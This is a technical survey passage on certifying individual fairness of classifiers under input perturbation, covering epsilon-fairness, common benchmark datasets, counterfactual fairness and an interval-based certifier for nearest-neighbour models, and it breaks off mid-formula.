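# Certified individual fairness under input perturbation

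## What individual fairness asks of a classifier

Individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in every respect that matters to an automated decision receive the same decision, whatever their gender or race. Public interest in the fairness of automated decisions rose sharply in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica, the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, though the program's maker disputed this. Since then, many researchers have measured unfairness or tried to reduce it. Fewer have tried to prove, for a given model and person, that no one sufficiently like that person would get a different decision. Such a proof is called a certificate, and a program that searches for one is called a certifier.

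### A loan decision

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. The description consists of features, which for a loan might be income, debts, years in the current job and gender. Developers usually build a classifier by training it, which means using an algorithm to fit it to past cases with known outcomes. A protected attribute is a feature, such as gender or race, that should not change the decision.

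Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by taking their income, subtracting half of their debts and another 30,000 dollars, and adding 2,000 if the applicant is a man. It approves the loan if the score is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and an applicant's margin is the distance to that boundary, which we can read off the score in this example. A woman with an income of 45,000 dollars and debts of 28,000 scores 1,000 and gets the loan. A man with the same figures scores 3,000 and also gets it, so the bonus for men makes no difference in her case. A woman with an income of 43,000 and the same debts scores minus 1,000 and is refused, although the bank would lend to a man with her figures. The same formula is therefore fair to one applicant and unfair to another, depending on where they are relative to the boundary.

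Deleting the gender term prevents a model's answer from changing when only gender changes, but other features may carry the same information. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of zip code, which can stand in for race. Deletion also does nothing for two applicants of different gender whose incomes lie a few hundred dollars apart, one just above the boundary and one just below it. A fairness requirement that covers them needs a looser notion of similarity than being identical.

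### Similar people, similar treatment

Most of this work rests on a principle from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), that people who are "similar with respect to a particular task should be classified similarly". Two people with the same income and repayment record are similar for a loan but may be quite different as candidates for a nursing post. Dwork and colleagues assumed a task-specific distance between people and required that the treatment of any two people differ by no more than the distance between them. Their classifiers may decide partly by chance, so treatment means the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might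 impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

This leaves the owner of the classifier much freedom. One advertiser may look for customers with good credit and another for customers with poor credit, and both can satisfy individual fairness under the same distance. A classifier that gives everybody the same answer also satisfies it, because it never separates similar people, but such a classifier is useless. A fairness figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) gives an example from Adult, a census dataset on which the task is to predict high or low income. Always predicting low income is right for 75.4% of the test cases and perfectly fair under any notion of similarity.

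A suitable distance is difficult to define. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the principle with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but objects that somebody has to define similarity anew for each context and that the principle does not compare people who are not similar. Dwork and colleagues counted access to a suitable distance among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Research on certification mostly uses a simpler definition, in which two people are similar if they differ in protected attributes and differ only slightly in each of the other features. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* by John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) lets the user choose a threshold for each set of features from knowledge of the domain. *Fairify* by Biswas and Rajan (2022) gives the example of an age difference of five years. A person's similar set contains all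 inputs that count as similar to that person, and a counterexample is a pair of similar inputs with different predictions.

Group fairness, by contrast, compares rates between groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, holds when the bank approves the same share of women as of men. John and colleagues describe group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one, since a single badly treated pair violates it. Either can hold without the other. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that interviews the expected share of minority candidates without trying to pick the strongest, so the interview rates meet parity but good candidates lose out. They also give an example in which individual fairness holds but parity fails. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of everybody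 else. A lender who shows people with low scores a worse offer treats similar people similarly, yet most of the minority sees the worse offer and most of the majority sees the better one. The lender could even replace the worse offer with an openly hostile message and lose nearly all of its minority customers while keeping most of the others.

### Testing and proof

The techniques for proving individual fairness come largely from research on adversarial robustness. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but change the label after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier is robust at that photograph if its label is correct and stays the same under every alteration up to a chosen size. Ranzato and colleagues separate these two conditions and call the second one stability. Individual fairness needs only stability, because it does not depend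 on whether granting the loan was the right decision. Robustness also has no protected attributes. It usually allows a small change to every feature, whereas a fairness check lets gender or race change completely.

One way to look for unfairness is to try many similar inputs and compare the answers. A single counterexample proves the classifier unfair, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is fair. Suppose we count as similar to the woman who scored 1,000 everyone of either gender whose income and debts are each within 700 dollars of hers. A woman who earns 700 less and owes 700 more scores 1,050 lower, so the bank refuses her. But an applicant drawn at random from the similar set has only about one chance in 1,570 of being refused, so a tester who tried 1,000 random applicants would miss the violation slightly more than half of the time. Better search helps, and John and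 colleagues mention Aequitas, a testing tool that starts at random and then searches near any case that showed discrimination. They add that neither this tool nor its rivals can guarantee the absence of bias. When features take real values, the similar set usually has infinitely many members, so no tester can check them all.

A proof can cover everyone in the similar set by working out the worst case. If the 700 dollars is replaced with 500, a woman's score can fall by at most 500 for income and 250 for debts, which leaves at least 250. A man's score is 2,000 higher, so everyone in the similar set gets the loan.

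The calculation is short only because the score is a weighted sum. For most other models, finding the exact worst case takes a lot of computation. John and colleagues study the harder problem of checking a model on all pairs of similar inputs at once. They note that no algorithm can solve this problem for arbitrary programs, and show that it is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree two, so in practice exact answers can take exponentially long.

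Many certifiers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that is easy to compute and contains every output the model can produce on the similar set, and possibly others. Suppose the bank's program adds the applicant's income to the score in one line and subtracts half of it in a later line. If income can vary by 500 dollars either way, the score can vary by 250. A certifier that bounds each line separately computes a variation of 750, because it includes an impossible applicant whose income is 500 too high in the first line and 500 too low in the second. If this wider range of scores stays above zero, the certifier has proved that the bank approves everyone in the similar set. If the range crosses zero, the cause may be a real applicant or an impossible one, and the calculation can't distinguish between them.

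This is why a certifier needs three verdicts:

- **Certified**: the certifier has proved that the whole similar set receives one prediction.
- **Violated**: the certifier has found a counterexample.
- **Unknown**: it has managed neither.

Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan, checks neural networks with a constraint solver. It can certify fairness, find a violation, or return "unknown" when time runs out. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a certifier for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by the most similar cases on record. This certifier doesn't look for violations, so it returns only "certified" or "unknown".

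A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the fairness property fails, and complete if it certifies every input at which the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "certified" would be complete. Researchers in this field insist on soundness and give up completeness when they must, since a false certificate is worse than a missing one. Incompleteness can lower the certified fraction, which is the share of test points at which the certifier proves fairness. Li and colleagues point out that, with a sound certifier, this fraction is a lower bound on the share of test points at which the model is fair. The gap between the two shares depends on both the certifier and the model.

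### The benchmark datasets

Most certification experiments use the same few public datasets. The sizes below are those Le Quy and colleagues list for the raw data, except for Health, which their survey does not cover.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Size | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person in the 1994 US census data earns more than 50,000 dollars a year | 48,842 people | Sex, race, age |
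| COMPAS | Whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, is arrested again within two years | 7,214 defendants | Race, sex |
| German Credit | Whether a bank customer is a good or bad credit risk | 1,000 people | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | Whether a customer of a Portuguese bank will take out a term deposit | 45,211 people | Age, marital status |
| Crime (Communities and Crime) | Whether a US community has more violent crime than the median | 1,994 communities | Racial composition |
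| Health (Heritage Health) | Whether a patient's Charlson index, which predicts ten-year survival, is high or low | Over 55,000 patients; other counts are higher | Age, sex |

Adult and COMPAS are the most widely used datasets in fairness research. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 articles that use Adult and 81 that use COMPAS, with German Credit third at 35. Newer datasets have not replaced them. *FairRF* (2026), a method for tuning models towards fairness, uses Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and German Credit, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses Adult and Health.

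Papers that name the same dataset may use different versions of it. For COMPAS, Le Quy and colleagues keep 6,172 records after cleaning, Ranzato and colleagues use 5,278, and Li and colleagues report 10,500. The spread is wider for Health, where *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports over 55,000 patients, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports 147,473, and the training and test sets of Ranzato and colleagues total 218,415 samples. Small gaps between papers' results on one dataset may be due only to these differences in the data. In Crime, each "individual" is a whole community, and Ranzato and colleagues treat the state where it is located as the attribute that should not matter.

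The data also have faults. The $50,000 income threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* both accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to it. The outcome in COMPAS is a new arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Individual fairness does not require the recorded outcomes to be right, so a model trained on them can treat similar people alike and still repeat the bias in the records. Li and colleagues address part of this problem. Their certifier can also check whether a prediction would stay the same if up to a chosen number of wrong training labels were corrected. The fault that matters most here is in German Credit, whose documentation long suggested that one column revealed each applicant's sex. A single code in that column covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, yet many studies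 have used it to infer sex. A certificate that changing this attribute does not change the prediction may be mathematically valid, but the column does not reliably record anyone's sex.

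## Epsilon-fairness as a robustness property

A proof of fairness needs an exact definition, and the definitions that certifiers use go back to an inequality from Dwork and colleagues. Let M(x) be the list of outcome probabilities that a classifier gives to a person x. Let d be the distance between two people, and D the distance between two lists of probabilities. The classifier is fair if, for all people x and y,

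D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For a loan decision, this is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval.

Most certifiers deal with deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same label. The statistical distance between two people's outcomes is then 0 if their labels agree and 1 if they differ. So the inequality requires equal labels for any two people at a distance below 1 and requires nothing of other pairs. The distance between people therefore only determines which pairs count as similar, and a yes-or-no rule can do the same.

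### Labels and scores

Li and colleagues state such a rule under the name epsilon-fairness. The prediction for an input x is fair if every input x′ that meets two conditions receives the same label as x:

- x′ differs from x in at least one protected attribute;
- x′ differs from x by at most ε in each unprotected feature.

When ε = 0, only protected attributes can change, a special case that Li and colleagues call "individual fairness". A single ε for all features makes sense only if they share a scale, since a difference of 5 is small for income in dollars but large for years of schooling. Biswas and Rajan therefore give each unprotected feature i its own limit εᵢ. Li and colleagues' algorithm does the same, and their experiments set each limit to 1% of the feature's range. They vary only numerical features, because a small change to a category such as occupation usually makes no sense.

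The thresholds that John and colleagues attach to sets of features can express the same idea. A feature with a threshold of zero must stay fixed and one with an infinite threshold can change by any amount, so protected attributes get an infinite threshold. This allows a protected attribute to change but doesn't require it to, so the set of individuals similar to a woman contains other women as well as men. Under the slightly different wording used by Li and colleagues and by Biswas and Rajan, the set contains only men if sex is the only protected attribute. In what follows, protected attributes may differ but need not, unless the text says otherwise.

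Epsilon-delta fairness compares scores instead of labels. John and colleagues introduced it, and *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a network f with a numerical output. The network is fair if |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every pair of inputs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε. Dwork's inequality requires this condition to hold for every ε, with δ = ε.

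A guarantee about scores does not always ensure equal decisions. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 0.5 or more, and δ is 0.05. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfy the condition but lead to opposite decisions. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both lead to approval, even though they violate the condition. Epsilon-delta fairness does guarantee that anyone whose score is more than δ from the cut-off gets the same decision as similar individuals.

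### Fairness as stability

Fairness has the same form as stability, a property already used in research on adversarial robustness. Let P(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker can produce by altering x. A classifier C is stable at x if C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x). Ranzato and colleagues define fairness through a similarity relation S, a set of pairs of inputs. The classifier is fair at x if C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ such that (x, x′) is in S.

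Let P(x) be the similar set of x, meaning all x′ for which (x, x′) belongs to S. The two definitions then coincide, so a classifier is fair at x exactly when it is stable on P(x).

The proof is a single substitution, and the result means that a program that can prove stability on a set of any shape can also prove fairness. An ordinary robustness check usually covers one small region around x, but a similar set consists of several such regions, one for each combination of protected values, and they can be far apart.

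For each combination of protected values, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) holds those values fixed and looks for the largest distance the other features can move before the label changes. It then keeps the smallest of these distances. With five values for race and two for sex, this means solving ten robustness problems. In each, the label to preserve is the one the person actually received, so the distance is zero if changing only race already changes the decision.

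The other difference is that fairness ignores the true label, so a bank can check it for a new applicant before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. But an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses can also receive a certificate, as long as the bank would refuse everyone similar.

Fairness is also monotonic. If a classifier is fair at x for a relation S, it is fair at x for any relation contained in S, because there are fewer comparisons to pass. Raising ε only adds people to the similar set, so a certificate for ε = 0.1 covers every smaller ε, and a counterexample at 0.1 is still a counterexample at 0.2. The share of test points at which a model is fair therefore cannot rise as ε grows. *NNV3* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying neural networks, reports that on the Adult data the tool proved fairness for 87% to 89% of the samples when only the sensitive attribute could change,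 and for fewer as ε grew.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank rescales its data and computes

score = 2 × income − debt + 0.3 × sex − 1,

where sex is 1 for men and 0 for women. It approves the loan if the score is at least 0. Let ε be 0.1 for both income and debt.

For a man the bank approves, the worst case is a similar applicant who is a woman, earns 0.1 less and owes 0.1 more. The difference in sex lowers the score by 0.3 points, the lower income by 0.2, and the higher debt by 0.1, so the man needs a score of at least 0.6 for the bank to approve everyone similar to him. For an approved woman, a change of sex would add 0.3 points, so her worst case is another woman with less income and more debt, and she needs a score of at least 0.3.

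If similar people must differ in sex, her similar set contains only men. The least favourable of them loses 0.3 points through income and debt and gains 0.3 through sex, so he has the same score as she does. She then needs only the 0 that got her the loan. Refusals mirror approvals, with the sexes exchanged:

| Applicant | Fair if sex may differ | Fair if sex must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Man, approved | score of at least 0.6 | score of at least 0.6 |
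| Woman, approved | score of at least 0.3 | always |
| Woman, refused | score below −0.6 | score below −0.6 |
| Man, refused | score below −0.3 | always |

The bank would approve a woman with a score of 0.1 and every similar man, so she passes if the test compares her only with men. But it would refuse a similar woman who earns 0.1 less, whose score is −0.1. The first woman should therefore get a certificate if it is only supposed to show that no similar man fares better or worse than she does, but not if it is supposed to show that the bank treats similar people alike.

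### Reading the distance off the model

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) give another way to interpret the margin of 0.6. They think it may be easier to judge whether a given distance is reasonable than to construct one from scratch, so they start from a finished model and look for a minimal distance under which it is fair. Minimal means that no other distance of the same kind makes the model fair while being less than or equal to this one for every pair.

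If every kind of distance is allowed, the minimal one is simply the difference between the model's outputs, which explains nothing. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict the search to weighted distances that add up the differences in the individual features, or powers of them. For a linear regression model with coefficients β₁ to βₙ, they prove that exactly one such distance is minimal:

d(x, y) = |β₁| × |x₁ − y₁| + … + |βₙ| × |xₙ − yₙ|.

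Two scores cannot differ by more than this sum. They differ by exactly this much when every feature changes in the direction that lowers the score, so the weights cannot be smaller. For the bank's score, the distance is twice the difference in income, plus the difference in debt, plus 0.3 if the sexes differ. The largest differences that ε = 0.1 allows give a distance of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is the margin an approved man needs. An auditor can also see that the bank values being a man as much as 0.15 of extra income, and can object to that without having proposed a distance.

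Neural networks have no such formula, so Yeom and Fredrikson choose a distance first and then change the model to fit it, using a technique from robustness research called randomised smoothing. The smoothed model adds random noise to an input and outputs the probability of each label under that noise. If the noise has a density proportional to exp(−2d(0, t)) at each point t, moving the input by a distance r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e²ʳ, and so changes the probability of each label by at most the same factor. They derive that the statistical distance between the two outputs is at most (e²ʳ − 1)/(e²ʳ + 1), which is never more than r. Dwork's inequality therefore holds for all pairs of inputs, whatever the original model was.

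This guarantee is stronger than the usual robustness result for smoothing, where the guaranteed distance varies from input to input. In experiments on four datasets, networks smoothed with Gaussian noise were often about as accurate as the originals. But the guarantee covers only probabilities, so if a bank uses a cut-off to turn them into a yes or no, two very similar applicants can still get different decisions.

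### Noise, categories and both

For experiments, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, defined several similarity relations that Ranzato and colleagues later adopted for trees. Three of them matter most:

- NOISE: numerical features may differ by up to a threshold, and everything else is equal. The threshold is 0.3 standard deviations, which is 3.95 years of age in Adult.
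- CAT: everything is equal except certain categorical attributes, such as gender in Adult and German Credit or race in COMPAS.
- CAT + NOISE: numerical features may differ by up to the threshold, whatever the values of those categorical attributes.

CAT is epsilon-fairness with ε = 0. NOISE leaves the categorical attributes unchanged, so it is ordinary stability. CAT + NOISE allows both kinds of change together, so it corresponds to epsilon-fairness with a positive ε.

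Ranzato and colleagues' formula defines their combined relation, NOISE-CAT, as the union of NOISE and CAT, although their description in words suggests that it also allows both changes at once. Under the formula, two people are similar if they differ slightly in numerical features or differ in category, but not if they differ in both. In the bank example, an approved man needs a margin of 0.3 to withstand either noise or a change of sex alone, so 0.3 is enough for the union, but withstanding both at once requires 0.6. A man with a score of 0.4 would therefore pass NOISE-CAT and fail epsilon-fairness.

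Under the union, a test point passes exactly when it passes NOISE and CAT separately. The share that passes both can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares, nor smaller than their sum minus 100%. For a random forest on the Crime data, Ranzato and colleagues report 86.22% for CAT, 31.83% for NOISE and 32.08% for NOISE-CAT, so the combined figure is too high by one of the 399 test communities. The NOISE and NOISE-CAT checks on this forest took about two seconds per community, compared with 0.12 milliseconds for CAT, and the verifier has a time limit. It probably timed out on one community in the NOISE run but not in the NOISE-CAT run.

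The figures of Ruoss and colleagues fit the stricter relation. For networks without fairness training, their certifier passed 75.4% of the test patients in the Health data under NOISE and 64.1% under CAT. Under a union, at least 39.5% should pass the combined check, but the reported figure is 24.7%. This is not conclusive, since the figures may come from different networks and the certifier can fail to certify fair inputs. Still, a NOISE-CAT figure for trees should not be compared with a CAT + NOISE figure for networks as if they measured the same thing.

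### One person or every pair

Each margin above is local, meaning that it concerns one applicant and everyone similar to that applicant. Li, Ranzato, Ruoss, Yadav and their colleagues certify local fairness. John and colleagues, Biswas and Rajan, and Benussi and colleagues aim for global fairness, which requires equal treatment for every pair of similar inputs in the whole domain. Some researchers use the term "individual fairness" only for the global version. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes individual fairness as a global property, in contrast to robustness around a specific input, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifying it as a search for any pair of similar inputs with different outcomes.

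Dwork and colleagues' inequality applies to all pairs of real individuals, whereas a global certifier searches every possible combination of attribute values. One counterexample that John and colleagues found in a linear model for the Adult dataset is a 60-year-old married professional with a bachelor's degree who works eight hours a week. The model predicts a high income if he is white and a low one if his race is "Other". It fails certification even if nobody in the dataset matches this description.

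Local certificates suit a company that wants to give each customer a personal guarantee, the setting Yadav and colleagues have in mind. Benussi and colleagues object that checking a finite set of people doesn't show whether the model is unfair to someone else. They are right, so a local certified fraction describes only the people tested. But global fairness with a positive ε is too strict in most cases, because some pair of similar people nearly always falls on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, therefore use a version that ignores inputs on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

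The wording about protected attributes makes no difference at the global level. Suppose a classifier treats every similar pair of different sexes alike, and consider two similar women. If we change only the sex of one of them, the resulting man is similar to both women, so both receive the same decision as he does, and therefore as each other. This argument works as long as the domain includes this man. A local check at one woman does not compare him with the other woman, which is why the two wordings gave different margins for the bank's applicants.

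### Who sets epsilon and the distance

A certificate is only useful if the set of individuals it treats as similar is well chosen. Researchers mostly choose ε for convenience. Ruoss and colleagues use 0.3 standard deviations, which is almost four years of age in the Adult dataset. Li and colleagues use one per cent of the range, which would be less than nine months for people between 17 and 90. Neither number comes from a study of which age differences should matter for an income prediction.

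Ruoss and colleagues assign the choice to a data regulator, who writes it as a readable logical formula. Such formulas can express more than a fixed ε. In one of their examples, two law students of different racial groups are similar if their ranks by grades within their own groups differ by less than 24, even if the grades themselves are far apart. This rule reflects a contested view of equal merit. Writing it as a formula lets everyone see what is in dispute but does not settle it. Ruoss and colleagues concede that even a diligent regulator may unconsciously build biases into the rule.

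A prediction that is fair at one ε is also fair at every smaller ε, so a certifier can report the largest ε at which a person's prediction is fair and let the reader decide whether it is large enough. *FairProof* reports a lower bound on this value. This approach avoids fixing ε in advance, but someone must still decide how a year of age compares with a thousand dollars of income, and a change of units can alter the result. Some researchers learn how to weight the features from data, but this still requires judgement in choosing the data.

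### Deleted attributes and proxies

Deleting the protected attribute gives fairness at ε = 0 without any certifier, and John and colleagues have evidence that this can be done with little loss of accuracy. On each of four datasets, they trained one linear model with the protected attributes and another with those attributes masked, meaning set to zero throughout the training data. Their verifier found a counterexample for all four ordinary models and proved all four masked models fair at ε = 0. With masking, test accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points on German Credit, stayed the same on two datasets and rose on the fourth.

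Masking the protected attribute in the training data does not guarantee fairness at ε = 0, however; the feature must be removed from the model's input. John and colleagues also trained models that score an applicant by closeness to stored training cases, and two of the four masked models of this kind still had counterexamples, probably because the measured distance still depends on the new applicant's protected attribute.

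Even real deletion does not guarantee fairness at a positive ε. Without the term for sex, the bank's approved applicants all need a margin of 0.3, because income and debt can still move. That is half what an approved man needed before, but an applicant of either sex with a score of 0.2 still fails. The applicant fails because small changes in income and debt could reverse the decision, not because of sex. Zhao and colleagues accept this consequence and count global robustness as a form of fairness, since it too requires similar predictions for similar people. Assessing discrimination in particular also requires the result for ε = 0 and knowing whether the model takes the attribute as an input.

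The more serious objection is that the definition detects only the direct use of a protected attribute and misses proxies, even perfect ones. Suppose the bank replaces sex in its formula with a district code that happens to be 1 for every man among its customers and 0 for every woman. Every decision about these customers stays the same, yet the model is now fair to all of them at ε = 0, because changing a woman's sex leaves her district code at 0.

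An auditor who knows about the district code can answer this by widening the similar set, letting the code vary freely along with sex, which restores the original margins. Benussi and colleagues do this with weighted distances. Protected attributes get weight zero, and the weights of other features can depend on how strongly they correlate with the protected ones. A feature with a low weight can then vary widely between people who count as similar. This works for proxies that somebody has identified, but many features are partly proxy and partly legitimate information. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) cites height as another proxy and adds that even reasonable predictors, such as study time or earlier health care, can depend on protected attributes. Letting all of them vary freely would leave little to predict from.

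### Changing one attribute and nothing else

Changing only the sex in a woman's record may produce a record that doesn't describe the man she would have been, or any man at all. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), a paper on testing for discrimination, distinguishes ceteris paribus comparisons, which change only the protected attribute, from mutatis mutandis comparisons, which also adjust whatever that attribute has influenced. Epsilon-fairness with ε = 0 makes the ceteris paribus comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) criticises this kind of comparison, arguing that most protected attributes, if not all, are social constructs. If race consists partly in how schools and employers treat a person, it can't be changed without also affecting that person's education and income.

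The main alternative is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It requires a causal model, a set of equations describing which features influence which others. The method infers from a person's record the background factors that the protected attribute did not cause, changes the attribute from a to a′, recomputes every feature that depends on it, and compares the predictions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a classifier as counterfactually fair if the probability of each prediction is the same under a and a′, given everything known about the person. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) clarifies that the comparison holds fixed only features that do not descend causally from the protected attribute.

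The two notions give different results in the bank example. Suppose that, at equal skill, being a man raises income by 0.15. Changing only a woman's sex raises her score by 0.3. Her causal counterpart also earns 0.15 more, which adds another 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If the bank deletes the term for sex, the model is fair at ε = 0, but the causal gap of 0.3 remains. Requiring epsilon-fairness at ε = 0.1 doesn't remove this gap either, because the income difference of 0.15 puts the counterpart outside the set of people counted as similar to her.

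The bank could instead correct for the pay gap and compute 2 × (income − 0.15 × sex) − debt − 1. This score is counterfactually fair under the assumed causal model because it depends only on skill and debt. But it lowers a man's score by 0.3 compared with a woman who has the same income, so it fails epsilon-fairness at ε = 0. A woman with a score of 0.1 gets the loan, while a man with identical finances scores −0.2 and does not. Neither notion implies the other, and no choice of ε makes this score satisfy both, because a larger ε only makes epsilon-fairness harder to satisfy.

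The terminology obscures this difference. *NNV3* uses "counterfactual fairness" for a test that changes only the sensitive attribute, with ε = 0, and John and colleagues describe that test as a simplified form of the causal notion. Such a certificate does not account for the attribute's influence on other features.

One advantage of epsilon-fairness is that it needs no causal model. A certifier needs only the classifier and a description of the similar set, so two auditors who agree on ε are checking the same property. Counterfactual fairness lacks this advantage. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that its users must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to the actual one. Two auditors who model the pay gap with different equations can reach opposite verdicts on the same bank.

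Impossible people in the similar set don't invalidate a certificate, because a proof that covers them also covers every real person in the set. They matter when the certifier finds a counterexample, because the person who would have received the other decision may be someone who could never apply.

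## Certifying nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training data. To classify a new case, it computes the distance from that case to every training point and returns the most frequent label among the K nearest. The usual distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the features. For example, if K is 3 and two of the three past customers nearest to a loan applicant repaid their loans, the bank lends.

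In the earlier examples, we could calculate the worst case for the bank's score from a formula. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such formula, and two members of the same similar set may have different neighbours. Li and colleagues therefore use abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of whole sets of inputs instead of on single inputs. Their certifier runs the nearest-neighbour algorithm with a range of distances in place of each distance, then checks whether any vote these ranges allow could change the label.

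### From distances to ranges

Let x be the applicant, t a training point and εᵢ the limit on feature i. Similar applicants have values between xᵢ − εᵢ and xᵢ + εᵢ. The value farthest from tᵢ is |xᵢ − tᵢ| + εᵢ away. The nearest is |xᵢ − tᵢ| − εᵢ away, or 0 if tᵢ itself lies in the interval. Each feature can vary independently of the others, so one applicant can be at the extreme in all of them at once. The distance between t and the members of the similar set therefore has these bounds:

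lower bound = √( Σᵢ max(|xᵢ − tᵢ| − εᵢ, 0)² )

upper bound = √( Σᵢ (|xᵢ − tᵢ| + εᵢ)² )

Suppose an applicant has a rescaled income of 1 and debts of 0.5, and ε is 0.1 for both. A past customer had an income of 1.3 and debts of 0.55. Similar applicants differ from this customer by 0.2 to 0.4 in income and by 0 to 0.15 in debt, so their distance from the customer is between 0.2 and √(0.4² + 0.15²), or about 0.43. The applicant's own distance is about 0.30.

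These bounds are exact for a single training point, because some similar applicant lies at each end of the range. Computing them takes one pass through the features, even though the set of similar applicants is infinite.

### Which points can be neighbours

Li and colleagues give an example with K = 3 and five training points, which have the ranges below. They give no labels, so suppose that three of the first four points have the label y, which is also the label predicted for the applicant, and that the other one has a different label, y′.

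| Training point | Lower bound | Upper bound | Label | Possible neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 25.4 | 29.4 | y | yes |
| t₂ | 30.1 | 34.1 | y | yes |
| t₃ | 35.3 | 39.3 | y | yes |
| t₄ | 37.2 | 41.2 | y′ | yes |
| t₅ | 85.5 | 90.5 | either | no |

The third-smallest upper bound is 39.3, so every similar applicant has at least three training points within that distance. The fifth point is never closer than 85.5, so it cannot be among the nearest three. The fourth can be as close as 37.2, so the certifier has to keep it as a possible neighbour.

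The certifier takes the K-th smallest upper bound on distance as a cut-off and keeps every point whose lower bound does not exceed it. This never discards a point that could be among the K nearest neighbours of a similar applicant. At least K points have upper bounds at or below the cut-off, so they are nearer to every similar applicant than any point whose lower bound is above the cut-off.

Points exactly at the cut-off must be included. When ε = 0 and no attribute changes, each range shrinks to a single distance and the K-th neighbour's distance is the cut-off, so a strict inequality would exclude that neighbour. Li and colleagues print the formula with a strict inequality, but their description and proof include equality.

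### Counting the votes

The certifier now knows which points could vote, but not which of them vote together, so it assumes the combination least favourable to y. Let S be the set of possible neighbours with a label other than y. In the worst case all of S votes, and points labelled y fill the remaining K − |S| places. If c is the number of points in S with the most common rival label, y is certain to win when

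c < K − |S|.

In the example, S contains only t₄, so c is 1 and K − |S| is 2. The certifier proves that the prediction is y for the whole similar set, because any three of the four candidates include at least two labelled y. If S has K or more members, the worst case contains no votes for y, and the certifier returns "unknown".

### Changing the protected attribute

The distance formula has no separate term for protected attributes. Taken literally, Li and colleagues' rule of varying only numerical features would leave gender fixed. But their certified share on Student, a dataset of school results, falls from 60.0% to 44.6% when they also require that gender make no difference. Their program must therefore change gender somewhere, but the paper doesn't explain how.

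Sex can be coded as 0 or 1 and given a limit of 1 in the formula. This is sound but imprecise. For a woman coded 0, the interval runs from −1 to 1, so the formula allows a squared difference of up to 4 from a male training point, although the largest possible value is 1. Setting the smallest squared difference to 0 and the largest to 1 removes the impossible values.

Running the certifier separately for each sex, as FairProof does with its robustness checks, is more precise still. Suppose the applicant and the past customer in the loan example are both women. Women similar to the applicant are between 0.20 and 0.43 from the customer, and similar men are between 1.02 and 1.09. A single range for both sexes would run from 0.20 to 1.09 and include the distances between 0.43 and 1.02, which no similar applicant has. It would also ignore that changing an applicant's sex from female to male brings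 all the male training points nearer and moves all the female ones farther away.

With this coding, changing an applicant's sex moves them ten times as far as the permitted change in income does. The effect of sex on a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions therefore depends partly on how the developer scaled the sex column.

### Training labels that may be wrong

The certification described so far assumes that the training labels are correct. But loan officers may have recorded some reliable customers from a minority as bad risks, and a classifier that copies the labels of an applicant's nearest neighbours will copy these errors too. Li and colleagues call a prediction label-flipping fair if it stays the same under every correction of up to n training labels. The certifier can check this together with epsilon-fairness, which compares similar people rather than similar datasets, to ensure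 that every similar applicant gets the same label under every corrected dataset.

Nobody needs to know which labels are wrong. The definition allows any n of them to be, including labels of people outside the minority, so it demands more than protection against one known pattern of bias. It also rules out simple enumeration for all but small n. With q possible labels and a training set T, the number of corrected datasets is

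Σₘ C(|T|, m) × (q − 1)ᵐ, for m from 1 to n,

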